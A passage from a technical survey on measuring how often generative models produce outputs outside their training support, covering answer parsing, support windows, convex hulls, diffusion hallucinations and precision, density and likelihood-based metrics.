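One popular remedy is to have a second language model extract the answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) applies five regular expressions in order, then a fallback pattern, and also sends each response to a small model that returns only the answer letter. It uses the model's result when there is one. In the *EuroLLM-22B* comparison, verdicts from a language model correlated with human marks at 0.96 or above. But that model was given the correct answer, and an out-of-support test has no single correct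 answer to supply. An extractor might turn "4!7;" into 417, erasing the error the experimenter wanted to count.

*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) prompts the model that produced the output to state its final answer again. This makes accuracy scores depend less on the extraction rule, but it changes what an out-of-support rate measures, because the restated answer is a new sample from a new prompt.

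### Languages that have no ready-made parser

No parser for ordinary sentences is as exact as the one for integers. The model's probabilities are a possible substitute, but research on "impossible" languages suggests some caution in using them. *Mission* (2024) introduced a set of these languages, made by systematically altering English text, to test the claim by Noam Chomsky and others that language models learn impossible languages as easily as human ones. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) concludes from perplexity on test text that larger models can learn such languages.

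Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, tested whether small GPT-2-style models could tell apart the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a pair, and how well they could generate text. Performance on the pairs declined only gradually on the altered languages, but when generating text, the models produced far fewer high-quality sentences at longer lengths.

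This result measures sentence quality, not membership in the support, so it doesn't give an out-of-support rate. The KL bound would still lead us to expect the difference between the two tests. An excess loss of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over 50 tokens, and the bound then permits an R of up to 39%.

Some altered languages allow a partial check. If the rule reverses the word order, the checker can undo the reversal in each output and apply whatever test it has for English. But if the rule shuffles the words completely at random, every order is possible, so no output can fall outside the support because of word order alone.

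### What to divide by

Suppose a model produces 1,000 samples, of which 900 fall inside the training support, 40 fall outside it and 60 cannot be parsed. Counting the unparseable samples as outside gives an out-of-support rate of 100/1,000, or 10%. Counting them as inside gives 40/1,000, or 4%, and dropping them gives 40/940, or 4.3%.

| | Inside | Outside | Unparseable | Count as outside | Count as inside | Drop |
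|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 40 | 60 | 10% | 4% | 4.3% |
| Model B | 920 | 70 | 10 | 8% | 7% | 7.1% |

Model B is better under the first rule, and model A is better under the other two. For n samples with o outside and u unparseable, the three rates always come in the same order (as long as at least one output parses):

o / n ≤ o / (n − u) ≤ (o + u) / n

The largest of these figures is the estimate of R. Dropping the outputs that fail to parse instead estimates the probability that an output is outside the support given that it parses. That is the right figure for a user whose software discards unparseable outputs and draws again. Reported alone, it can make a bad model look good. If a model produces 999 unparseable strings and one output inside the support, such as "417;", the rate is zero.

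The smallest figure, 4%, is useful mainly as a lower limit. A better parser would bring model A's rate down to 4% if all the failures are correct outputs in odd formats, but the rate would stay at 10% if none are. Until someone has read the failures, the result is a range from 4% to 10%.

Papers treat outputs that cannot be parsed differently. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts failed extractions as wrong answers, partly because following the format is itself a skill. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* excludes them on the grounds that they reflect problems with the model rather than the parser, which seems to me a reason to count them.

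When the parser finds no answer, *ABCD* substitutes a random one. In the integer example, a random number from 0 to 999 would be in range 40% of the time. Model A's rate would then be 7.6%, which wouldn't be a meaningful measure of either the model or the parser.

The simplest remedy is to report all three counts, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need. If the experimenter changes the parser after reading the failures, they should run the new version on every saved output from every model, including outputs that parsed before.

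The problem also occurs in published results. *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations* compares two notations for predicting pieces of molecules. With DeepSMILES, 54.2% of the predictions were valid, against 43.5% with SMILES. Among valid predictions, the average similarity to the correct fragment was nearly the same, at 0.66 for DeepSMILES and 0.67 for SMILES. If invalid predictions score zero, DeepSMILES is clearly ahead, with an average of about 0.36 against 0.29.

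### Discarding invalid molecules or ruling them out

An alternative is to use a notation that rules out unparseable outputs, such as SELFIES, in which every string decodes to a valid molecule. Michael Skinnider's *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models* (2024) argues that this is a mistake. According to *Ludwig Link*, a publication of his institute, Ludwig Cancer Research, he found that invalid outputs tend to be low-likelihood samples, so discarding them improves what remains. He also found that forcing every output to be valid hampered learning and limited the range of molecules the models explored. *ChemFixer* (2025) cites his experiments as evidence that SELFIES biases the chemical space a model learns and weakens generalization.

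If 100 of Model A's 1,000 samples are poor and 60 of those are unparseable, discarding the 60 reduces the share of poor samples from 10% to 4.3%. A notation that decodes every string would have an unparseable rate of zero by construction, but it would keep all 100 poor samples without identifying any of them. Filtering helps only if the unparseable strings are the poor samples, because discarding good answers in the wrong format wastes data.

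Researchers kept trying to repair invalid strings after Skinnider's result. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (2025) converts invalid SMILES to SELFIES and back, which always produces a valid molecule. It separates syntactic errors, such as an extra closing parenthesis, from semantic ones, such as an atom with too many bonds. A three-way checker could label syntactic errors "unparseable" and semantic errors "outside". It has to run before any repair, because repair reduces both counts to zero.

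### Valid JSON with the wrong contents

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema specifying the JSON answer's required fields and data types. The texts included Wikipedia passages, scanned documents converted to text and meeting transcripts. An answer that failed to parse or broke the schema scored zero for its contents.

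Overall, GPT-5.4 passed the format check 99.3% of the time and got 79.8% of the values exactly right. Gemma-4-31B passed 94.3% of the time and got 77.8% right. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the accuracy among answers that passed: about 80.4% for GPT-5.4 and 82.5% for Gemma. So the order of these two models depends on whether the failures stay in the denominator. (The researchers work for a company, JigsawStack, and use interfaze.ai email addresses. A model called Interfaze-Beta is sixth on their leaderboard, so an independent replication would be welcome.)

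Errors in content are more common than errors in format. GPT-5.4 almost always produced valid JSON, but its whole answer was correct only 46.9% of the time. In one case, a model wrote "American country music artist" where the source said only "country music artist", an error that any schema validator would accept.

A schema can also miss a rule that a program could easily test. In one task described in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, the model had to assign 11 classes weights that summed to 1, and only 86.2% of its predictions complied. The JSON was correct, but the weights often had the wrong sum, so the right label for those predictions is "outside", not "unparseable".

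## Checking values against a support window

A support window is a reference set stated as one or more ranges of allowed values. After the parser turns "417;" into 417, the checker usually only has to compare it with two limits. In the running example, the window from 200 to 599 matches the true support exactly, so the comparison is always correct. Most windows are less exact, because the limits come from a sample of the data or because some values between them are impossible.

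### Where the limits come from

The generating rule is the best source for the window's limits, but it is easy to be off by one. If the script behind the training strings calls Python's randrange(200, 600), the largest possible integer is 599, because the function excludes its upper limit. A checker that accepts 600 is too wide, and one that tests for "less than 599" wrongly rejects 599, which makes up 0.25% of the true data. Running the checker on 199, 200, 599 and 600 reveals either mistake.

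When nobody knows the rule, the simplest window runs from the smallest training value to the largest. With clean data, this window never extends past the true range but often stops short of it. Errors in the data can make it far too wide. A single erroneous "4177;" among thousands of training strings raises the upper limit to 4177, so "731;" passes the check.

Quantiles give some protection against errors in the data. A window from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is not distorted by extreme values as long as they make up less than 2.5% of the data at either end. But this window also has the 5% baseline failure rate described earlier, which makes it hard to spot a model error of 1%.

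### How much the observed range leaves out

Take n training values, drawn independently from one continuous distribution, and add a fresh draw from the same distribution. Rank all n + 1 values from smallest to largest. Nothing distinguishes the fresh draw from the others, so it is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. It falls outside the observed range only if it ranks lowest or highest, so

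P(outside) = 2 / (n + 1)

If the window runs from the smallest of n training values to the largest, a perfect sampler's output falls outside it with probability 2/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. For n = 100, this is about 2%. For a quantile window that runs from the r-th smallest value to the r-th largest, 2r of the n + 1 equally likely ranks for a new value lie outside the window, so the probability is 2r/(n + 1). With 1,000 values and r = 25, that is 5.0%.

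These figures are averages over possible training sets, and the range of a particular set can leave out more. With 100 values, the observed range leaves out more than 4.7% of the true distribution about one time in twenty. The share left out follows a beta distribution with parameters 2 and n − 1. Reducing the average to 0.1% takes about 2,000 values. The draws also have to be independent. For example, a hundred temperatures from one week in July give a poor idea of the range for the whole year.

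Ties make a support window fail less often for integers than for continuous values. After 400 draws from the 400 permitted integers, a fresh draw falls outside the observed range about 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.5% under the formula for continuous values. Requiring an exact match to one of the same 400 draws rejected 37% of fresh draws. The window rejects far fewer because it accepts every integer between the lowest and highest observed, and all of those happen to be permitted here.

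### Many numbers at once

An output with several numbers needs a window for each. Suppose an output has 50 independent coordinates, and each window is the range of that coordinate across 100 training examples. A new example from the true distribution stays inside all 50 windows with probability (99/101)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.37, so even a perfect sampler would produce outputs with at least one coordinate outside its window about 63% of the time. Reducing that rate to 1% would take about 10,000 training examples.

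Together the 50 windows form a box. The convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex set that contains them all, is a tighter choice. (In two dimensions, its edge is a rubber band stretched around the points.) It lies inside the box, so it rejects at least as many true outputs. The ranking argument carries over. A fresh point lies outside the hull of n others exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all n + 1 points, and each point is equally likely to be a corner, so

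P(outside the hull) = expected number of corners / (n + 1)

On a line, the hull of n training points has two corners, so the chance that a new point from the same distribution falls outside it is again 2/(n + 1). In high dimensions, nearly every point is a corner because probability concentrates near the boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes. In a 100-dimensional ball, 63% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius.

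*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. If there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d training points, the chance that a new point falls inside their convex hull tends to zero as d grows. As a rough guide, that threshold is about 670,000 points in 50 dimensions and 11 trillion in 100. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds that other families of distributions also need exponentially many points.

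Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues projected MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 50,000 training images, onto a few random dimensions. With 10 dimensions, 83% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. That share dropped to 12% with 20 dimensions and to zero with 30. The researchers conclude that models almost always extrapolate in high dimensions, so extrapolation in this sense doesn't indicate poor performance.

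Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the choice of space. He compressed the last hidden layer of image classifiers to 4 or 8 dimensions, which was enough to preserve their accuracy, and found that most test images lay inside the hull in that space. Accuracy depended more on closeness to training examples than on hull membership. Both sets of measurements can be right, because a non-linear change of coordinates can move a point into or out of a hull. Neither study tested generated outputs, but a checker that used the hull of raw pixels would reject almost every genuine image.

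### Holes and impossible combinations

Suppose the training integers were all even. A window from 200 to 599 would still accept 417, which the training process could not produce. A model that learned the first digit perfectly but picked the last digit at random would be wrong half the time, yet its measured out-of-support rate would be zero. Held-out data would not reveal the error, because valid values all pass when a reference set is too wide. Comparing the last digits of the outputs with those of the training data would reveal it, and adding a test for evenness would fix the checker.

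Numbers can also fall inside their individual windows but form a combination outside the support. Suppose each training string holds two integers from 201 to 599 that add up to 800, such as 417 and 383. There are 399 valid pairs, but checking each integer separately accepts 399 × 399 = 159,201 pairs. A model that drew each integer independently and uniformly from its range would always pass this check but would produce the wrong sum 99.7% of the time, so the checker has to test the sum as well.

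Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) state such rules for images in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*. In their ToyShape data, each image contains at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and at least one shape in total. An empty image passes the window for each shape, since a count of zero is allowed, but breaks the rule on the total. In the shapes data of Aithal and colleagues, by contrast, each of the three columns is empty half the time, so an empty image is an ordinary training example.

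To count the shapes, Fu and colleagues trained a network on images with up to three of each kind. A counter trained only on valid images would have had no examples of two squares. For photographs of hands, a separate classifier first sets aside images too distorted to count. Fu and colleagues also tested standard image-quality scores as a replacement for the count, but these correlated strongly with the share of distorted images and only weakly with the share of wrong counts.

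Chess also needs rules about the whole board, because checking each square separately would pass a board with two white kings. The checker used by Bhosale and colleagues reads the position from the image and requires each side to have one king, at most eight pawns, and at most sixteen pieces, with no pawns on the first or last rank. It ignores castling rights and whose turn it is, which a picture doesn't show. They note that no practical algorithm can decide whether a legal game could reach a given position. The checker therefore accepts some boards that no legal game could produce. Even so, 71% of the boards from a standard diffusion model failed the check.

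A window may also have to change with the prompt. Suppose the prompt gives one integer between 200 and 599, and the next integer is always between 0 and 99 higher. Over all prompts, the second integer runs from 200 to 698. After a prompt with 417, the right window is 417 to 516, so 250 is impossible even though it falls inside the wider window. If the rule is known, the checker can calculate the limits for each prompt. Estimating the limits from data takes many training values per prompt. With only 20 continuous values, a perfect sampler would fall outside the observed range 9.5% of the time.

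### Samples that fall between clusters

Aithal and colleagues show that models generate samples in the gaps in their training data. They drew 50,000 training points from the mixture described earlier, whose three clusters are centred at 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation σ of 0.05. They trained a diffusion model on these points and generated 100 million samples. Some samples fell between neighbouring clusters, where there were no training points, and these were rarer farther from the clusters.

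Their rule treats a value as impossible if it lies more than 6σ from every centre. This gives three windows, 0.7 to 1.3, 1.7 to 2.3 and 2.7 to 3.3. A true draw falls outside them about twice in a billion, so 100 million true draws would contain 0.2 such values on average. A single window from 0.7 to 3.3 has the same outer limits but would accept every sample between the clusters as possible.

| Sample | One window, 0.7 to 3.3 | Three windows, ±6σ |
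|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | inside | inside |
| 1.5 | inside | outside |
| 2.4 | inside | outside |
| 3.4 | outside | outside |

A window from the smallest to the largest training value would run from roughly 0.8 to 3.2 and have the same flaw. The convex hull is the same window in one dimension, so it has the flaw too.

The failures are rare. Bhosale and colleagues measured them for a similar mixture, with centres at 1, 1.5 and 2 and a σ of 0.035. About 52 samples per million fell outside the ±6σ windows. (Their paper once gives σ as 0.35, presumably a misprint, because at that width the windows would overlap and leave no hole.)

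In two dimensions, Aithal and colleagues arranged 25 clusters in a square grid and trained a model on 100,000 points. The stray samples again lay between nearest neighbours. When they rotated the grid into a diamond, clusters side by side along the horizontal axis were no longer nearest neighbours, and no samples appeared between them.

In the diamond, a checker that tests each coordinate separately can also accept positions where there is no cluster. The cluster centres have nine different horizontal positions and nine vertical ones, which allow 81 combinations, but only 25 contain a cluster. In the upright grid, all 25 combinations of five rows and five columns contain one, so separate windows don't cause this problem.

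The shapes data has a joint constraint rather than a gap on a line: no image contains the same shape twice. After training on 5,000 images, about 5% of the generated images broke this constraint. Averaging the pixels of two valid images would produce faint shapes, but the repeated shapes were solid. Aithal and colleagues therefore argue that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. As evidence, they offer a two-dimensional t-SNE map of that representation, in which images with two squares lie between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom.

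This evidence is weaker than it looks. Balestriero and colleagues tested t-SNE and seven other dimensionality-reduction methods on the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the convex hull of the others. The resulting maps made the corners look as if they lay between one another.

Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. The right support window for a finger count is the single value 5, but the model generated some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. The researchers labelled 130 generated images by eye and report 88 with five fingers and 40 with the wrong number. This is evidence against a common explanation for bad hands, that hands in training photographs are often small or partly hidden, because the hands in this training set were neither.

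### Why the model fills the gaps

The score sets the direction of each step that a diffusion model takes. It is the gradient of the log density,

s(x) = d/dx log p(x)

and it points towards more probable values. For the three clusters with no noise left, the true score is about −189 at 1.49 and +189 at 1.51. A sample just below the midpoint gets a hard push towards 1, and one just above it gets a hard push towards 2.

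A neural network has trouble learning such an abrupt jump. Aithal and colleagues found that the learned score was much smoother than the true one between the clusters, especially in the last 20 steps. Samples there get only a weak push, and some never leave. When the researchers used the true score instead and kept the rest of the sampling process the same, no samples fell between the clusters. This is strong evidence that the learned score causes the failures in the Gaussian mixtures. Nobody can run this control on photographs of hands, because their true score is unknown.

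Bhosale and colleagues approached the question from the other side by making the learned score smoother on purpose. Penalizing large network weights did this, as did training on less data, and both put more samples outside the windows. They also derive a lower bound on the model's density at a point outside the support. If δ is the distance from the support, then

p(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

Here C is the lowest density the model gives to any point of the support, S is the largest size of the score nearby, and L limits how quickly the score can change. A smoother score has a smaller L, which raises the bound. But the bound gives only the minimum leakage, so lowering it doesn't guarantee that the actual leakage falls, and the experiments are more persuasive than the proof.

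Their training method adds a penalty for smooth scores and weights the late steps more heavily. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) starts from the same explanation and uses a higher derivative to find the regions where the learned score is uncertain. The table gives the out-of-support rates that Bhosale and colleagues report for a standard diffusion model.

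| Data | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters on a line | 0.0052% | 0.0027% |
| 25 clusters in a grid | 1.18% | 1.08% |
| Shapes | 29.5% | 3.0% |
| Playing cards | 22.4% | 2.3% |
| Chess boards | 71.0% | 56.0% |

The penalty helped in every case, though very little on the grid. For hands, one table in the paper shows a fall from 11.0% to 5.0% and another from 23.3% to 5.2%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The figures for images come from 600 samples each. The 29.5% for shapes is not comparable with the 5% in the original experiment because the training set was different and the newer checker rejects shapes that are missing or in the wrong region as well as repeated ones.

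More training data reduced the rate in every experiment that tested it. Aithal and colleagues varied the training set from 25,000 to 500,000 points and found fewer stray samples with more data. The standard model of Bhosale and colleagues failed 89.7% of the time when trained on a quarter of the shapes data and 29.5% of the time when trained on the full set. The distance between clusters also affects the rate. When Aithal and colleagues moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between it and the cluster at 2.

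The evidence on the number of sampling steps is more mixed. Aithal and colleagues found that more steps reduced failures in their Gaussian mixtures. Fu and colleagues found the same on simple synthetic images, but going from 25 to 100 steps often didn't help with hands. On chess boards, Bhosale and colleagues measured 61.8% with 50 steps and 66.3% with 250, with no clear trend in between. Results on small mixtures therefore don't reliably predict how step count affects complicated images.

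Some researchers also object to treating all interpolation as a fault. In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) point out that a hand with a skin tone between two in the training set is a valid new image, while a finger position between two others may produce a sixth finger. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) likewise links interpolation to both valid new images and errors. A gap in the training values therefore doesn't prove there is a hole in the support, and the experimenter needs some other reason to exclude the values in the gap.

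Triaridis and colleagues use a classifier to find the most likely category at each step and steer the sample towards it. This removed 73% of the impossible images on the original shapes data and 45% on hands. Bhosale and colleagues object that the method loses variety on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. They cite a recall of 0.23 for it and 0.51 for their own method, where recall is the share of real images that the generated ones cover. Triaridis and colleagues say that recall did not fall significantly in their tests.

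### When models train on their own samples

Stray samples become more common when models are trained on them. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on the 25-cluster grid, drew 100,000 samples, trained the next model on those alone, and repeated the process. By generation 20 the clusters had almost merged into one. With the shapes data, the share of impossible images grew exponentially from its initial 5%.

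A good checker can reverse this growth. Bhosale and colleagues started with 90,000 images of playing cards and, in each round, generated 15,000 more, discarded the invalid ones and added the rest to the training set. Over six rounds the rate fell from 7.98% to 1.07%. Filtering may not explain the whole drop, because the original data also stayed in the training set, unlike in Aithal and colleagues' experiment. If the same checker both filters the data and measures the result, any kind of error it misses would enter the training set and could become more common without raising the measured rate.

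### Detecting impossible samples without a window

At each step, a diffusion model also predicts the finished output. Aithal and colleagues noticed that this prediction settles early for valid samples but keeps changing for impossible ones. Their detector computes its variance over a chosen range of steps, from T₁ to T₂:

Hal = (1 / |T₂ − T₁|) · Σ (x̂ₜ − x̄)²

Here x̂ₜ is the prediction at step t and x̄ is its average over those steps. Discarding the samples with the highest values gave these results:

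| Data | Impossible samples removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters on a line | 95% | 98% |
| 25 clusters in a grid | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

For the shapes, this would reduce the share of impossible images from 5% to about 0.3%, though half of the discarded images would be valid. If only 52 samples per million are impossible, as in the similar mixture, removing 49 of them would also discard about 20,000 valid ones. Counting the samples the detector flags would then overstate the out-of-support rate by a factor of nearly 400. The detector can be a useful filter, but it can't replace the three windows. *When to Lock Attention* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same variance in video editing to decide how firmly to hold the background fixed.

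Even the value of variance as a filter is disputed. Triaridis and colleagues searched for the best settings and discarded the 10% of samples with the highest variance. The number of impossible images fell by 18% on the original shapes data, by 12% on a variant with one kind of shape per image, and by 9% on hands. If they did not replace the discarded samples, discarding 10% at random would have reduced the number by about as much on the last two datasets.

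The two teams' results for the shapes data are hard to reconcile. Removing 95% of the impossible images while keeping 95% of the valid ones also discards about 10% of all samples. The sampler may partly explain the discrepancy, since Triaridis and colleagues report results with 25 steps, while Aithal and colleagues used 250 for the shapes. The range of steps also matters. Aithal and colleagues used the last 15 steps for the three clusters but a much earlier range for the shapes, and they list this choice as a limitation. Anyone using the detector on new data therefore needs samples that a reliable checker or a person has already labelled.

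## Estimating the support from data when no rule is known

No program can decide whether a paragraph of English or a photograph of a street could have come from the process behind the training data. The experimenter has only real examples, and nearly every valid new output would fail a test that required an exact match to one of them. Researchers instead measure an output's distance from the real examples or the probability a model assigns to it. Both methods estimate the reference set from data, and the estimate can be badly wrong.

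### Balls around the real examples

The best-known distance method comes from Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. It works on images as follows:

1. Take equally many real and generated images (50,000 of each in most of the paper's experiments).
2. Embed every image, which means turning it into a list of numbers that reflects its content. The paper uses the activations of a late layer of VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. Raw pixels would be a poor choice, because shifting an image by one pixel can change many of them.
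3. For each real image, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real images, and draw a ball of that radius around it. The paper uses k = 3.
4. Count the generated images that lie inside at least one ball.

The result is called precision:

precision = generated images inside at least one ball / all generated images

The union of the balls is the reference set S, so 1 − precision estimates R. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) likewise interprets precision as an estimate of the probability the model assigns to the support of the real data. Swapping the real and generated images gives recall, which measures how much of the variety in the real data the model covers.

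Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with ten clusters in a plane. The real data occupied five clusters, and a simulated generator occupied between one and ten. Precision was correct every time, but separate clusters in two dimensions are an easy case.

### Six points on a line

Suppose the training data for the integer example contains only 240, 320, 400, 480, 560 and 4000, where the last is a typing error for 400. On a line, a ball is an interval. With k = 2, the balls are:

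| Real point | Distance to second neighbour | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 160 | 80 to 400 |
| 320 | 80 | 240 to 400 |
| 400 | 80 | 320 to 480 |
| 480 | 80 | 400 to 560 |
| 560 | 160 | 400 to 720 |
| 4000 | 3520 | 480 to 7520 |

A model generates 350, 417, 731, 5000 and 9000. Only the first two are in the true range of 200 to 599, so 60% of the outputs are outside the support. But the outlier's ball contains 731 and 5000, so precision is 80% and the estimate of R is only 20%. Without the outlier, the balls would cover 80 to 720 and the estimate would be correct for these five outputs, although "700;" would still be wrongly counted as inside the support.

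Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recognized that balls grow large where data is sparse. They argue that this matters little for a large population, because few generated images should land there. To score single images, they discard the half of the balls with the largest radii. In this example, that would leave the balls around 320, 400 and 480, which together cover 240 to 560. The checker would then reject 731, but it would also reject the valid integer 210.

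The argument that few images land in sparse regions fails if a model concentrates its outputs there. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) constructs an extreme case from the two training points farthest apart, which are 240 and 4000 in our example. A model that generates only these two has a precision of 100%, since both are real points. With k = 1, the ball around each generated point reaches the other, so the balls contain all six real points and recall is also 100%.

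### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed a repair. Instead of asking whether an output lies in any ball, they count how many balls contain it. For M generated outputs, the score is

density = (1 / kM) · Σ (number of real balls containing each output)

In the example, 731 lies in one ball and contributes 1/2, while 417 lies in three balls and contributes 3/2. A model that always wrote "5000;" would have a precision of 100% but a density of 0.5.

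Density averages 1 when the model matches the data exactly, but it can exceed 1, so 1 − density is not an out-of-support rate. For example, a model that writes "417;" two-thirds of the time and "9000;" the rest of the time has a density of exactly 1, even though a third of its outputs are impossible.

Naeem and colleagues replace recall with coverage, the share of real balls that contain at least one generated output. If the model is perfect and both samples are large and equal in size, coverage should be about 1 − 1/2ᵏ. They chose k = 5 with 10,000 samples because this gives an expected coverage of about 0.97. Coverage can show that a model produces too little variety, but it does not measure R.

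They also compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution. Precision was 0.68, which would mean that a perfect generator leaves the support 32% of the time. Density was 1.06. When they added one outlier to the real data and moved the generated distribution towards it, precision eventually rose, although the generated data was moving away from almost all the real data, while density hardly changed.

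Changing the embedding can change the result even more. For generated handwritten digits, Naeem and colleagues measured a density of 0.047 with a network trained on photographs and 0.491 with the same type of network with random weights. They consider the second figure more sensible because the digits looked good and digits are unlike the first network's training photographs.

*A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) finds the density metric unreliable as the number of samples grows. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) gives an example in which real outliers inflate the metric, and limits the radii of the balls to address this.

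### Tests that every metric failed

In *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of metrics on artificial distributions with known differences. The pairs included precision with recall and density with coverage (the clipped versions appeared later). They wrote the pass criteria as code.

The most relevant test for R draws real data uniformly from one unit hypercube and generated data uniformly from another, with the two cubes overlapping in 20% of their volume. The correct precision is therefore 0.2, and the correct R is 80%. None of the six precision-like metrics came close to the correct value.

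Geometry explains much of this. In 64 dimensions, a 20% overlap requires the cubes to share about 97.5% of their length along each axis, since 0.975⁶⁴ ≈ 0.2. The cubes are therefore shifted by a distance of only about 0.2, while two random points in one cube are typically about 3.3 apart. Balls wide enough to reach a neighbouring point extend past the edge of the cube, so they contain many impossible points.

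All six also failed when the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and matched in many others. An output with one impossible detail may differ from real data in the same way when compared by distance. None of the six could reliably distinguish integers from continuous values, but most of these failures occurred only when the steps between integers were very small compared with the spread of the data.

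The metrics did better on simpler tests. All six responded correctly when the generated distribution moved steadily away from the real one. When an outlier was added, density still responded correctly but precision did not. However, density also rose to around 200 in some high-dimensional tests where the two distributions differed, compared with about 1 for identical distributions.

Real data looks nothing like hypercubes, but the paper argues that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. It accepts that an imperfect metric can still be useful. Such a metric can help someone who only wants to know which of two models is better, but it helps much less with estimating R, which is an absolute quantity. The paper concludes that no current metric is suitable for absolute evaluations.

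### Thresholds on likelihood

Another approach is to train a model on real data and reject any output to which it assigns a low probability or density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, an image model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN.

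The table shows the average bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Test images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. On average, this makes the density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher for the house numbers. A threshold low enough to accept most of the real test photographs would also accept nearly all the house numbers.

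Two other types of model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, showed the same pattern. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. For a simplified version of Glow, the researchers explained the gap by the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log-density. Le Lan and Dinh's objection, that changing coordinates can reverse a ranking by density, applies even to a perfect model.

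Dividing the model's likelihood by that of a second model, trained on altered images, can help. But in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), the results of one version depended heavily on brightness. Its detection score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.995 when the house numbers were darkened to a fifth of their brightness and 0.312 when they were brightened by 80%.

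Another problem with using the tested model's own likelihood is that a threshold is most likely to miss the errors that contribute most to R. Suppose a badly trained model gives the first digit 7 a probability of 0.2, about the same as each valid digit. It will often generate invalid integers such as 731 and assign them about the same probability as valid ones such as 417.

### Why the most likely output may almost never occur

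If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and is flipped 100 times, the most likely single sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they account for 13% of the probability. The number of tails is between 5 and 15 about 94% of the time.

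These common sequences are called typical. More precisely, the entropy H of a distribution is the average of −log p(x) over its own samples, and an output x is typical if its value is close to that average:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For the coin, H is about 32.5 nats. A sequence with ten tails has a value of exactly H, but a sequence of 100 heads has a value of only 10.5, so it is too probable to be typical.

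In a high-dimensional normal distribution, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell around it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that something similar happens with images. In their tests on a model of clothing images, an all-black image had the highest density of any input, but they never saw the model generate one.

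One test averages −log p over a batch of images and compares the result with the average for the training data. A large difference in either direction is evidence that the batch did not come from the training distribution. The allowed difference is set by repeatedly resampling real data held out from training. The test detected several of the dataset pairs that a simple likelihood threshold misses, but results for the same pair varied greatly between models.

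Typicality also differs from membership in the support. The all-heads sequence is possible, so a support checker must accept it, even though a typicality test rejects it. Conversely, foreign data passes the typicality test if its likelihoods match those of the training data. When the test averages over a batch, one impossible output among a hundred may barely change the average. A batch of one avoids this problem but gives the test much less evidence.

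### What researchers have tried for text

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, applied the ball method to text. They embedded each text with GPT-2 Large, compressed the embeddings while keeping 90% of their variance, and drew the balls with k = 4 around 4,000 real and 4,000 generated texts. Scores for one chat model stopped changing much at about 3,000 samples, though a stable estimate can still be wrong. Increasing k pushed both precision and recall towards 1.

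A check of the method used news articles with known topics. The reference set contained articles on world news and sport. One test set contained only world news, and another added business and science articles in equal numbers. MAUVE, an earlier score that combines quality and variety, was almost the same for both test sets. Precision and recall distinguished the set missing sport from the set with extra topics.

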